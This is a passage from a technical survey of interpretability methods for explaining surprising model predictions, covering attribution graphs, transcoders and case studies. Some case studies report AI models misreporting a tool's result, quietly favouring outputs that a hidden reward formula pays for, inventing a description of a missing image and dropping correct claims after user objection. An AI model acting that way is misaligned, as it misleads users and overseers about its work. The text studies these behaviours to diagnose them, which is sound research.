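The next step is to merge features that play the same role on this prompt into one group, called a supernode. A large transcoder often splits a concept into more features than the explanation needs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no single feature that was active on all of them. They group features by hand, which is slow and can produce labels that reflect what the researcher hopes to find. *ADAG* (2026) automates this step. It clusters units according to their connections to inputs and outputs and has a language model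 describe each cluster.

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes, with nodes weighted by their influence. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that can be traced to the output from the input tokens rather than from an error node.

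Suppose that a fifth of the input to "singular noun nearby" comes from errors and none of the input to "plural subject" does. The cabinet graph then has a completeness of 0.87 but a replacement score of 0.75. In a graph by Ameisen and colleagues for a sentence from a patent document, completeness is 0.80 and the replacement score is 0.61. With single-layer transcoders, the scores are 0.78 and 0.37, so graphs with nearly equal completeness can differ greatly in the chance of tracing a route to its origin. *CLT-Forge* reports scores of about 0.95 and 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Both scores describe the substitute model, so a graph could score 1.0 on each and still describe a computation that the original model doesn't perform.

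### Testing a graph in the original model

A graph is a set of predictions about what would happen if someone changed a feature. If "singular noun nearby" contributes 1.2 to the logit difference and nothing later responds to it, turning it off in the original model should lower the difference from +0.8 to −0.4, making "are" the more likely verb. Reversing its sign should lower the difference to −1.6.

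Ameisen and colleagues usually reverse features, and sometimes multiply them by much larger factors, because turning them off often has little effect. They suspect this is because other features and the error nodes carry some of the same information. They usually test whole supernodes and apply the change over the range of layers where it has the largest effect. With attention frozen, the effect on a feature's immediate neighbors is almost mathematically guaranteed, so the informative results are the effects two or more steps later.

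In one experiment, Haiku computed 36 + 59, and the graph had one pathway for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit but kept the correct tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. These results support the separation into two pathways more strongly than the detailed account of what the last-digit pathway computes.

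Hanna and colleagues used circuit-tracer to repeat a well-known test on Gemma-2 2B, which correctly gives Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. They multiplied the "Texas" features by −4 and set the "California" features to ten times the values they had in a prompt about Oakland. The top answer changed from Austin (44% probability) to Sacramento (30%). This is good evidence that the features can control the answer, but weaker evidence about how much they contributed at their normal strength, which is what an edge is meant to measure.

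The most useful test for the cabinet error would therefore be to replace the feature's activation with its value from the "cabinets" run, compare the resulting change with the edge's weight, and repeat the experiment while letting the attention patterns change.

### What frozen attention hides

An attribution graph holds attention weights fixed, so it shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. For example, when a passage about "Aunt Sally" is cut off after the second "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but omits the interesting part, which is how the model found the name that had followed "Aunt" before. Ameisen and colleagues report many such cases in which the graph is essentially useless, and they chose case studies where the problem was minor. The nine detailed investigations in the companion paper,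 *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), therefore don't show how often a graph will be informative for an arbitrary prompt.

The cabinet error could be one of the difficult cases. Suppose the "plural subject" feature is active at "keys" and reaches the last position through head H2, which gives "keys" an attention weight of 0.2. At a weight of 0.5, the feature's contribution would be −1.75 instead of −0.7, the total would be −0.25, and the model would choose "are". The graph would show the weak edge but not why it is weak.

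Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extend the graphs to cover this. If features describe the residual stream at both of the positions that determine a head's attention score, the score splits into one term for each pair of features:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} q_i^\top\, W_{QK}\, k_j \;+\; \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

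Here $q_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$ at the position doing the attending, $k_j$ is the contribution of feature $j$ at the position it attends to, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. In the cabinet example, "verb comes next" paired with "plural subject" might add 2.0 to H2's score for "keys", while "singular noun nearby" paired with "plural subject" might subtract 1.5. The nearby noun would then cause the error in two ways, by promoting "is" and by reducing attention to the real subject. ACC++, described earlier, also explains attention scores, but it traces directions in the head's own matrices rather than labelled features.

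The researcher also needs to know which heads carried each edge. The number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans one layer and they can calculate each head's share of it. But steps through the MLPs are then no longer linear, which makes those edges more specific to the one prompt.

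In the "Aunt Sally" passage, the relevant heads matched features that look for a name with features marking "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features only where these heads computed their attention, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and produced generic names for aunts. They had to intervene on 3–10% of all heads, probably because other heads took over when some stopped attending. When they froze the remaining heads, intervening on fewer than half as many was enough.

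In another case, Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Some attention heads attend from the color to "banana" when the two match, and others do so when they don't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" only in the attention calculation changed the answer to "No".

The method explains the attention score at each position separately, but the weights must add up to one, so a high score at one position lowers the weights at the others. H2 may attend little to "keys" because "cabinet" has a high score, and someone still has to inspect the other positions by hand to find that out.

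Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their absence matters. For example, a "plural verb comes next" feature might be active after "cabinets" but not after "cabinet". The graph of the error would then omit this feature, even though its suppression helped cause the error. Ameisen and colleagues recommend comparing two similar prompts to find such features, so a good comparison prompt is still useful even though a graph can be made from a single prompt.

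### Does the substitute work the same way?

A transcoder that imitates an MLP accurately might still use a different mechanism. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares this to two programs that sort a list by different methods and return the same result.

The first tests of attribution graphs against the original model were moderately encouraging. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the original model and measured how later features changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence predicted from the graphs. They also made matching changes in the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew over subsequent layers. A claim about two neighboring features is therefore safer than a claim about a path through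 the whole model.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at ICML in 2026, tests a cross-layer transcoder on a toy model that computes logical functions in a known sequence of steps. The transcoder reproduced the model's behaviour but replaced the sequence with a sum of one-step shortcuts. The design that keeps graphs short therefore also makes it easy to lose intermediate steps. If a language model first misidentified "cabinet" as the subject and then predicted a verb to agree with it, a graph might connect "cabinet" directly to "is" and omit the mistake. A toy model can't establish how often this happens in language models.

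Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 13 open single-layer transcoders for the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They compared how the transcoder and the real MLP respond to small changes in their input, which a graph's edges depend on. In Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was only about 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Nearly all of that similarity came from features that closely copy a single neuron. The remaining features alone reached about 0.05.

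These remaining features also depended heavily on chance. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders of a million features each, identical except for their random starting values, only about 22,000 features in one had a close match in the other. A label such as "singular noun nearby" could therefore belong to a feature that a second training run wouldn't produce. A sensible precaution is to check whether the feature appears in another transcoder or closely matches a neuron.

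The other features may still be meaningful. Transcoders had features for 76% of a set of specific two-word phrases, compared with almost none for neurons, and in the "red" example the transcoder features gave a cleaner description than the three mixed neurons. The tests also measured responses to very small changes, not to the larger interventions that researchers use to confirm a graph.

Another approach is to try the method on a behaviour whose circuit is already known. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, did this for GPT-2 small, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Earlier work had identified neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress those before it. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, and the resulting replacement model matched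 GPT-2 on 59% of tokens.

As expected, the graph contained features that promote larger numbers, but they matched the earlier neurons only loosely. Some of the strongest features promoted high numbers almost regardless of the starting year. One contributed only when that year was 11. Another favored even numbers after odd ones and was also active before the second half of phrases such as "pros and cons". A feature ranked 14th of 137 promoted small numbers, which works against the task. Goodfire selected the features from a single prompt and suggests that averaging over several would remove some distractions. But a feature that matters only for the year 11 might be what someone explaining a single surprising token is looking for. Similar prompts can help distinguish such a feature from an accident of training, but averaging over them could remove it.

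### Graphs built on neurons

A graph built from the model's own neurons needs no transcoder, so it has no reconstruction error. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage. Many used the MLP's output vector instead of the neurons inside it, and circuits built from that vector had to be about 100 times larger.

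They also changed how they assign credit, using a method called RelP. It leaves the model's forward pass unchanged, but in the backward pass it treats the nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers and divides credit equally where two signals multiply. RelP takes one backward pass, compared with ten for the version of integrated gradients they tested.

About 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough to reproduce nearly all of the logit difference on subject–verb agreement. The benchmark included sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which resemble the cabinet prompt. These circuits came from 300 pairs of training sentences, so the 200-neuron figure applies to a general ability rather than to one mistake.

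Arora and colleagues traced the question about Dallas in the instruction-tuned version of the model. They selected 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions from 257 with high scores, and these fell into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing five of the groups altered the top answer in the expected way, but changing the "state" group didn't. Changing one neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions.

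A neuron graph of the cabinet error would have no error node with an unexplained 0.3, but the same 0.3 might come from dozens of neurons that nobody can label. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons are about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when the neurons are strongly active, and harder at weaker activations. In the transcoder graphs they examined, neuron-like features made up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers for all but one of the transcoders. A practical compromise is to build both a neuron graph and a transcoder graph and trust the parts that agree.

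*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) used RelP to choose candidates and then checked them causally. In Pythia-1B, all 18 neurons in the final circuit were among the top 35 candidates, so the ranking was a good guide, but about half of those 35 weren't needed.

### Attribution without a graph

When the question is only which features mattered, a ranked list may be enough. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe such a method from OpenAI. They take the SAE features (which they call latents) at one middle layer and estimate how the loss on a completion would change if each returned to its average value. The loss is the negative log probability of the text. For a feature with direction $d_i$, the estimate is

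$$\delta_i = -(g\cdot d_i)\,\big((a-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

where $a$ is the activation vector, $\bar a$ its average over many prompts, and $g$ the gradient of the loss. To isolate a behaviour, they sample two completions of the same prompt, one with the behaviour and one without, and subtract the second score from the first.

If the two completions are the single tokens "is" and "are", the difference between their losses equals the logit difference, up to sign. The method is then attribution patching on SAE features, with an average activation replacing the one from a comparison prompt. Like attribution patching, it can be inaccurate when the gradient changes between the average activation and the actual one. It also doesn't show how one feature led to another.

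Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied attribution to whole responses from two models. One, which OpenAI had trained to give inaccurate health information, also behaved badly on unrelated topics. The other sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. Using 35 pairs of responses for the first model and 148 for the second, they found that the same feature ranked first for both. This feature was active on heated political writing. Strengthening it in models without these problems increased the bad behaviour by 53% and the undue agreement by 40%.

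Their comparison also shows that attribution works better than looking for unusual activity. More of the top 100 features by attribution could change the behaviour than of the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a well-behaved one. They also reduced the noise in these scores by averaging over tokens and pairs, which isn't possible with a single token.

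## What did tracing wrong answers reveal?

A model can give a wrong answer even though it has computed the right one. In the cabinet example, the plural subject pushed towards "are", but the nearby noun pushed harder towards "is". Researchers who trace real errors often describe them as one mechanism outweighing another. The table lists four such cases, only two of which include an intervention on the model.

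| Model | Surprising token | Foil | Method | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48 | 24 | Attribution graph | None reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 491 | 492 | Attribution graph | None reported |
| Seven models with up to 7 billion parameters | Wrong number of closing parentheses | Right number | Direct contributions to the logits | Strengthening reliable heads |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 9.11 | 9.8 | Groups of neurons with similar descriptions | Removing one group |

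### Computing 24 and writing 48

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports tests of the model before release, describes an error during training that Anthropic calls "answer thrashing". While solving for the area S of a triangle, the model derived −½S = −12, so S = 24, but it kept writing 48. In its reasoning, it wrote "I keep writing 48 by accident", stated several times that the answer was 24, and suggested that a demon had taken over. It then derived 24 again but gave 48 as the final answer.

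The correct answer was 24, but the training label was wrong, so reinforcement learning had given the model a higher reward for 48. That answer is therefore surprising given the model's own working, which it contradicts, but not given its training.

Anthropic used an attribution graph to trace the answer "48" to a "say 48" feature that was already active during the problem statement. It also used an activation oracle, a version of the model fine-tuned to describe in words what an activation represents. For one token of the problem statement, the oracle's description included "the standard answer is 48". Both results suggest that the model had memorised the answer and retrieved it while processing the question.

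This account covers both the training and the components, whereas OpenAI's account of the goblins covered only the training, but Anthropic reports no intervention on the "say 48" feature. The obvious test is to suppress it throughout the problem statement and see whether the model answers 24. The first 48 in the transcript is the best one to test, because the later ones could partly be copies of it. One could also keep the problem's wording and change its numbers so that the answer is, for example, 30. If the model still drifted towards 48, the memorised answer would be attached to the wording rather than to the exact problem.

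A graph that started from the difference between the "48" and "24" logits, instead of from the "48" logit alone, could also help show why "24" had the lower logit even though the model had just derived it.

Anthropic later revised its explanation in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It had also found thrashing in other situations, such as on variable names in code, and concluded that wrong labels are not always responsible. It now suggests a broader cause, memorised sequences of any kind. Thrashing appeared in roughly one in 10,000 training transcripts, about 70% less often than in the training of Opus 4.6. The model usually recovered, but occasionally gave up and returned something like an empty list. The wrong label is still a good explanation of why this particular answer was 48.

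Features for panic and frustration were active during some of these episodes, but the evidence suggests that the error led to something like distress rather than the reverse. In Opus 4.6, the panic feature was also active in many long stretches of reasoning that expressed no distress. In Mythos Preview, Anthropic averaged activations over 40 episodes and found that representations of stubbornness and outrage spiked when the wrong answer first appeared, then returned to normal once the model recovered. These representations may help prolong the thrashing, but they are unlikely to have started it.

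### Reporting 491 when the tool returned 492

The other error in the Opus 4.6 card came from a test with a rigged code tool. The user asked the model to use the tool on an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The researchers had set the tool to return 492, but the model reported that the tool had returned 491.

491 is arithmetically correct and is wrong only as a report of what the tool returned, so the foil is 492. In an early look, some of the active features were related to deception, and Anthropic wanted to know whether the model was misreporting the result on purpose.

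The attribution graph suggested a more innocent explanation. The model had computed the sum while reading the question, before it called the tool, and an "ends in 91" feature was active on the question. An "ends in 92" feature was active on the tool's result. When the model wrote its answer, attention heads brought in information from both the question and the tool's result, and the model gave the answer it had computed earlier.

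*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) returns to the same transcript and adds that the model attended more strongly to its earlier answer than to the tool's result, but doesn't explain why. One possible influence is the system prompt, which said that users could not see the tool's output but also told the model to report results accurately.

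Their method trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. They give more weight to claims that recur over several tokens, because the descriptions contain many false details. In this transcript, references to deception appeared at the misreported number but not before it. Anthropic had found the same order, with features for deception and mistakes active after "491". When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it produced replies such as "hmm, are you sure?"

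The order matters because whatever was active only after "491" can't have caused it. It is harder to show that nothing related to deception was active earlier, because the features came from an SAE trained on a single layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. The SAE could have missed a representation in another layer or one spread over many features.

### What a test of the 491 explanation would look like

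Anthropic reports no intervention on the features for 491 and 492. To illustrate what the graph predicts with invented numbers, suppose the logit difference (491 minus 492) is +1.5, with +3.0 from "ends in 91", −2.0 from "ends in 92" and +0.5 from everything else. The predictions assume that these contributions add up.

| Change to the model | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Turn off "ends in 91" in the question | Difference falls to −1.5, so the model reports 492 |
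| Turn off "ends in 92" in the tool's result | Difference rises to +3.5, so the answer stays the same |
| Replace "ends in 91" with "ends in 86", taken from another sum | The model may report 486 |
| Turn off "ends in 91" in the question when the tool returns 491 | The model still reports 491 |
| Turn off deception features before the answer | No change |

The replacement with "ends in 86" would be the most convincing if it worked, because general damage to the model is unlikely to produce that particular number. The run in which the tool returns 491 checks whether the model can still write 491 under the intervention. Turning off "ends in 92" doesn't change the answer, so its effect is visible only in the logits.

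Turning off the feature in the question might also do little because the model computes the sum again later. A researcher could test the route itself with path patching, changing only what the heads at the answer position read from the question. If the model then output 492, the earlier computation would be part of the cause.

A fair test also needs control interventions of the same size. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, researchers subtracted directions associated with recognising a test, and the model mentioned being tested less often. They also tried control directions from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. Most of these had a weaker effect, but one reduced the mentions by about as much as the test-recognition directions did.

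Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a controlled intervention on a different error in Opus 4.6. A user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model answered with numbers such as 42 and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd number.

The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the activation at the last character of the formula's closing tag. They converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, then added the difference to the model at that one token. This produced more odd numbers than adding a random vector did, and every answer was still a number. Since the edit did not specify which number to output, the result is good evidence that a representation of the reward influenced the choice.

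However, small changes to the prompt affected how often the error occurred, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. Someone trying to repeat the experiment would first need to check that the unmodified model still makes the mistake.

A failed intervention would be harder to interpret, because a feature for 491 could be part of the cause even if changing it in one layer did nothing. The same researchers tried to change Opus 4.6's apparently planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse". Adding the difference between the two descriptions worked about half the time, while replacing the whole activation had no effect. In an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, replacement worked consistently at the layer where earlier research had located the plan.

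### Signs of the right answer in a later model

The Opus 4.8 card describes a more automated search for such errors. Anthropic gave an AI investigator tools for reading features and logit lens results, then had it look for places where the model's internal representations didn't match its stated reasoning. The researchers ran it on many transcripts they had already flagged for concerning behaviour.

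In one case, a user asked about an image that wasn't there, and the model made up a description. Its written reasoning never mentioned that the image was missing, but a "missing attachment" feature was active while it reasoned. In another, the model dropped a correct claim after the user objected, and a "not legitimate" feature was active as it did so.

Anthropic describes such cases as the model knowing that its output is wrong, though not necessarily deceiving anyone strategically. The feature readings support only the claim that the activations contained relevant information. As with a probe, that doesn't mean later layers used it. Strengthening the "missing attachment" feature and checking whether the model then mentions the missing image would test whether the feature can affect the answer. Some of the matches may also be coincidental, because the investigator was looking for mismatches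 and could search every active feature.

### Too few or too many parentheses

The parentheses study has much more evidence from interventions. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could close the nested parentheses in a line of code such as `print(str(str(str(456`, which needs four closing parentheses. In these models, a run of one, two, three or four closing parentheses is a single token, so the model has to choose the right one of four tokens. They made a separate version of the task for each number of closing parentheses, with 350 prompts for finding the important components and 150 for the final test.

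All seven models were perfect when the line needed one or two closing parentheses. Most did badly with three or four, and none of the GPT-2 models ever got four right.

To find out why, the researchers applied the unembedding to the output of each attention head and many MLP neurons at the last position. This is the same calculation as direct logit attribution. A component counted as correct on a prompt if it gave the right token at least as high a score as each of the other three. The table shows how many heads were correct on at least 70% of the prompts in at least one version of the task.

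| Model | All heads | Accurate on one version | On two | On three | On four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 384 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 large | 720 | 18 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | 38 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 1,024 | 27 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama2-7b | 1,024 | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 1,024 | 23 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

One head in layer 30 of CodeLlama, the only one accurate on all four versions, was right almost 100% of the time. The full model averaged 96%, so the rest of the network was making this head's answer slightly worse. The head attended mainly to the first function name whose bracket was still open.

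Rai and colleagues call a mechanism sound if its component is accurate on more than one version of the task. Accuracy on only one version is weak evidence that a head counts brackets, because a head that always favored four closing parentheses would be perfect on the version that requires four and useless on the others.

Many components promoted wrong tokens along with the right one. One CodeLlama neuron promoted a single parenthesis when its activation was negative and both three and four parentheses when it was positive. Its average activation was −1.04 on prompts that needed one parenthesis and +1.29 on prompts that needed four. It therefore helped on the four-parenthesis prompts but couldn't distinguish four from three.

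The researchers then ranked the components, first by how many versions they were accurate on, then by F1 score. This score combines how often a component promoted a token when that token was correct with how often the tokens it promoted were correct. The researchers multiplied the top components' outputs by a factor between 1.1 and 2.0, chosen on separate prompts, and left the rest of the model unchanged.

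Strengthening ten attention heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on prompts that needed three or four closing parentheses. Strengthening up to 60 heads did the same for every other model, except GPT-2 small on prompts that needed four. Strengthening MLP neurons helped much less. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening five heads was enough to fix the three-parenthesis prompts, while strengthening 60 neurons changed nothing.

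Strengthening 20 heads also had little effect on general programming ability. The score on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, went from 30.5% to 29.9% for CodeLlama, from 11.6% to 17.1% for Llama2, and from 10.4% to 11.0% for Pythia.

Rai and colleagues conclude that the models had sound mechanisms, but faulty ones overshadowed them. The steering results are good evidence that the sound mechanisms existed, although only four heads in GPT-2 XL met the paper's definition of sound. So at least six of the ten heads that repaired the model were accurate on just one version of the task.

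The part about faulty mechanisms has less support. Suppose the reliable heads raise the right token's score relative to the wrong token's by 1.0, and everything else lowers it by 1.4. The wrong token then scores 0.4 higher, and multiplying the reliable heads' contribution by 1.5 puts the right token ahead by 0.1. This repair works whether the −1.4 comes from one head that miscounts brackets or from hundreds of small biases toward a more common token. Distinguishing these cases would require removing the suspected faulty components while leaving the reliable heads at their normal strength, but the main experiments only strengthen heads.

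Activation patching identified partly different heads. In Pythia, the two methods' top-five lists had one head in common, and strengthening the other four from either list gave nearly perfect accuracy. This is good evidence of redundancy, but it also means a successful repair doesn't identify a unique cause. In GPT-2 medium, strengthening ten heads gave about 100% accuracy, but also strengthening five that patching had found at earlier positions cut it to 4%. A head can matter for an answer without being a good target for strengthening, perhaps because later components depend on its output staying within a normal range.

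The study used only artificial prompts built from one template, which Rai and colleagues say may have exaggerated the gains. Their method also ranks components by averages, so explaining a single bracket error would still require patching on that prompt.

### Bible verses and 9.11

In an older case, researchers did remove the suspected source of an error. The research organisation Transluce looked into why Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct said that 9.11 is larger than 9.8 in October 2024. The surprising answer is 9.11, and the foil is 9.8.

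The investigation relied on descriptions of individual neurons. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), Transluce released a description of every neuron in the model, written by another language model with 8 billion parameters. On automated measures, the descriptions were about as good as a human expert's. An accompanying interface grouped neurons with similar descriptions and let users suppress them.

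Neurons associated with Bible verses and dates contributed to the wrong answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. This makes sense because verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, and September 11 comes after September 8. When Transluce removed the Bible-verse neurons, the model's accuracy on such comparisons rose by 21 percentage points.

That is stronger evidence than a graph alone, since the researchers changed the suspected cause and measured the result on more than one comparison. The label "Bible verses" is less certain than the effect, because the same neurons might respond to any pair of numbers separated by a punctuation mark, including section headings and software versions, where 9.11 also comes after 9.8. If neurons for software versions gave a similar gain, the label would be too narrow.

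A comment under *Introducing Transluce*, the organisation's announcement on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar repair. After the model said that "berry" contains no "r"s, the commenter found active neurons related to currency and Indian cities, perhaps because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the commenter suppressed them, the model correctly answered two. The explanation is plausible, but it is based on a single prompt, and someone who tries enough groups of neurons may find one that happens to change an answer the model only slightly favoured.

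The 2024 interface showed which groups of neurons mattered, but not a path from the input to the answer. Arora and colleagues have since built neuron graphs that show these connections for the same model. A graph of this error could show whether the Bible-verse neurons raised the score of "9.11" directly or changed how later layers compared the two numbers.

### Is competition a finding or an effect of the method?

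All four explanations describe a competition between a right and a wrong answer, partly because of how researchers measure errors. When they split a logit difference into contributions from each component, some will favor the right token and others the wrong one. The same would happen in an untrained model with random weights, which has no mechanism for either answer. Any error in that model could also be described as the wrong side outweighing the right one.

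The claim becomes informative when it means that each answer has its own source, which one can change separately. For 491 and 492, changing the sum in the question should affect one candidate, and changing the tool's result should affect the other. With the source of the wrong answer removed, the model should predict the right answer as strongly as it normally does.

Another check is to compare both scores with that of a third number, such as 487. If the model had computed 491 and also read 492, both should score much higher than 487. If 491 scored far above 492, but 492 scored no higher than 487, that would suggest the tool's result had little influence on the prediction.

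By these standards, the evidence in the 48/24 case is good, and it doesn't depend on the choice of foil. The model repeatedly wrote both numbers, so each was clearly a serious candidate. But no one has tested whether the "say 48" feature was the source of one of them.

The 491/492 graph also shows two plausible sources at different places in the prompt. But the researchers created the conflict by rigging the tool, so this case can't show how often competition causes errors in ordinary use.

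The Transluce result comes closest to the removal test, because accuracy rose when the suspected competing neurons were removed. This suggests that the model could often compare decimals correctly without their interference.

The parentheses study supports a looser version of the idea. Its reliable heads clearly can produce the right answer, but its "faulty mechanisms" include any unreliable component. The neuron that promotes three and four parentheses together doesn't fit neatly into either group. Its problem is that it separates the two answers poorly, and labeling it right or wrong would hide this.

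Some errors may not involve a suppressed right answer. Rai and colleagues also tried their method on arithmetic. Strengthening 30 heads raised Pythia's accuracy on multiplication from 14% to 35%, but GPT-2 XL stayed at 0% on both addition and subtraction. The method may have picked the wrong heads, but a simpler explanation is that GPT-2 XL had no working mechanism for addition or subtraction. Even then, a graph of one of its wrong answers would divide the features into those that support the correct number and those that oppose it.

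## What is known about language switches, missing emoji and invented facts?

For some surprising predictions, no correct token exists, so the model can't have ranked a wrong token above the right one. In 2025, people noticed that leading chatbots claimed there was a seahorse emoji but produced a fish or a horse in its place. Unicode, the standard that defines emoji, has no seahorse. We know about the cause only from reading the model's internal states. For unintended language switches and invented facts, researchers have also changed neurons, features or whole activations and observed the effect.

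### A vector with no matching emoji

In *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?*, Theia Vogel (2025) applied the logit lens to Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. In the middle layers, the lens showed "sea", "horse" and fragments of emoji, as if the model were building a seahorse emoji the way it builds any other.

*Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes an explanation it credits to Brian Huang. To output a token, the model has to build a final residual stream that matches the token's row in the unembedding. For the dolphin emoji, this would be something like a "dolphin" vector plus an "emoji" vector. For the seahorse, the model builds "seahorse" plus "emoji", but no row matches that sum. The model still has to output a token, so the highest scores go to tokens that partly match.

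Suppose only three directions matter, "emoji", "horse" and "sea", and the final residual stream contains one unit of each. A token's score is then the number of directions it shares with the stream.

| Token | Emoji | Horse | Sea | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse emoji | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Fish emoji | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| The word "seahorse" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Seahorse emoji, if it existed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

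The three real tokens tie, so small differences elsewhere in the vector determine which one ranks highest. This could be why a model's attempted correction often produces another wrong animal.

The lens readings fit this account, but they would also fit others. The prompt contains the word "seahorse", so "sea" and "horse" might show up in the middle layers even if the model had picked the fish another way, such as by looking up the closest existing emoji.

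Patching could distinguish these possibilities by comparing a request for the seahorse emoji with one for the dolphin emoji. If the account is right, replacing only the "dolphin" part of the middle-layer activation with the "seahorse" part should make the model output the same wrong animal as before. The reverse replacement should produce the correct dolphin emoji, and removing the "emoji" part should make the model output the word "seahorse". If the model had already selected a fish by that layer, changing the "seahorse" part would have little effect. *MicroLens* (2026) describes a viewer built for this kind of test. It shows the residual stream as a grid of layers and positions, and the user can read each cell with two lenses and then edit it.

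The experiment also has to target the right token. Many tokenizers split an emoji's bytes across several tokens, and the horse, dolphin and tropical fish emoji share the first three of their four bytes. If those three bytes form one token, that token is the correct prediction for nearly any animal emoji, and the anomaly appears only at the next token.

Even a successful experiment would not explain why the model first claimed that the emoji exists. For that mistake, the surprising token is "Yes" and the foil is "No". Vogel suggests that the model may have learned the claim from the many people who believe it, or may have generalised from the other sea animals in Unicode. Both explanations concern the model's training and do not depend on how it builds an emoji.

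### An English message with a Russian reply

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic, Spanish or another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a distressed message that mentioned drinking vodka at 3 a.m. Signs of Russian appeared inside the model several words before "vodka", which suggests that the word didn't trigger the switch.

Anthropic found them with an activation oracle, the tool it also used on the answer 48. Earlier oracles answered a specific question about an activation, but the one for Opus 4.6 writes 256 tokens of free text. Anthropic made it from an early version of Opus 4.6. For example, given the activation at the end of the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the oracle described a children's rhyme that was probably about a rabbit.

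In the Russian case, the oracle's description for the token "next" included the words "the text opens with Russian". The text up to that point was only "Mom is sleeping in the next". A few words later, at "sitting", the description mentioned broken English, probably translated from Russian. A sparse autoencoder feature for Russia, which raises the scores of tokens such as "Moscow", also became active at "next".

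Anthropic then applied the oracle to every token of five transcripts, which ended in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and searched the descriptions for language names. In all five, the eventual language appeared in the descriptions long before the reply, and more often than other languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found the same pattern with their natural language autoencoders. They also replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian.

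This is good evidence that the model represented the language early, and the edit shows that the switch didn't depend on the word "vodka". But the oracle's output, like a probe's, doesn't show that the early representation caused the Russian reply. An oracle is a capable language model, so it might infer "Russian" from traces in the activation that the original model never uses. The Russia feature makes that less likely for one transcript. Even so, a model can represent someone as Russian and still answer in English, so some further step must have led it to reply in Russian.

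All five transcripts contained a language switch. Comparing them with similar messages that the model answered in English would be useful. If "Russian" appeared just as often in the descriptions of those messages, its presence couldn't explain why only some replies switched.

Such descriptions can contain false details. In an example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a description of a couplet about a carrot included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were more accurate than specific ones, which is a reason to give more weight to a language that keeps coming up over a whole transcript. They also trained oracles that answer questions. Rewording a question shifted the oracles' test scores by around 10%, and one oracle gave a confident but invented reason for the model's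 behaviour.

To test for a cause, a researcher could suppress the Russia feature from "next" onwards and compare the scores of common Russian and English tokens at the start of the reply. If replacing the Russia feature with one for Korea led to a fluent Korean reply, that would be more convincing, for the same reason as in the "ends in 86" test.

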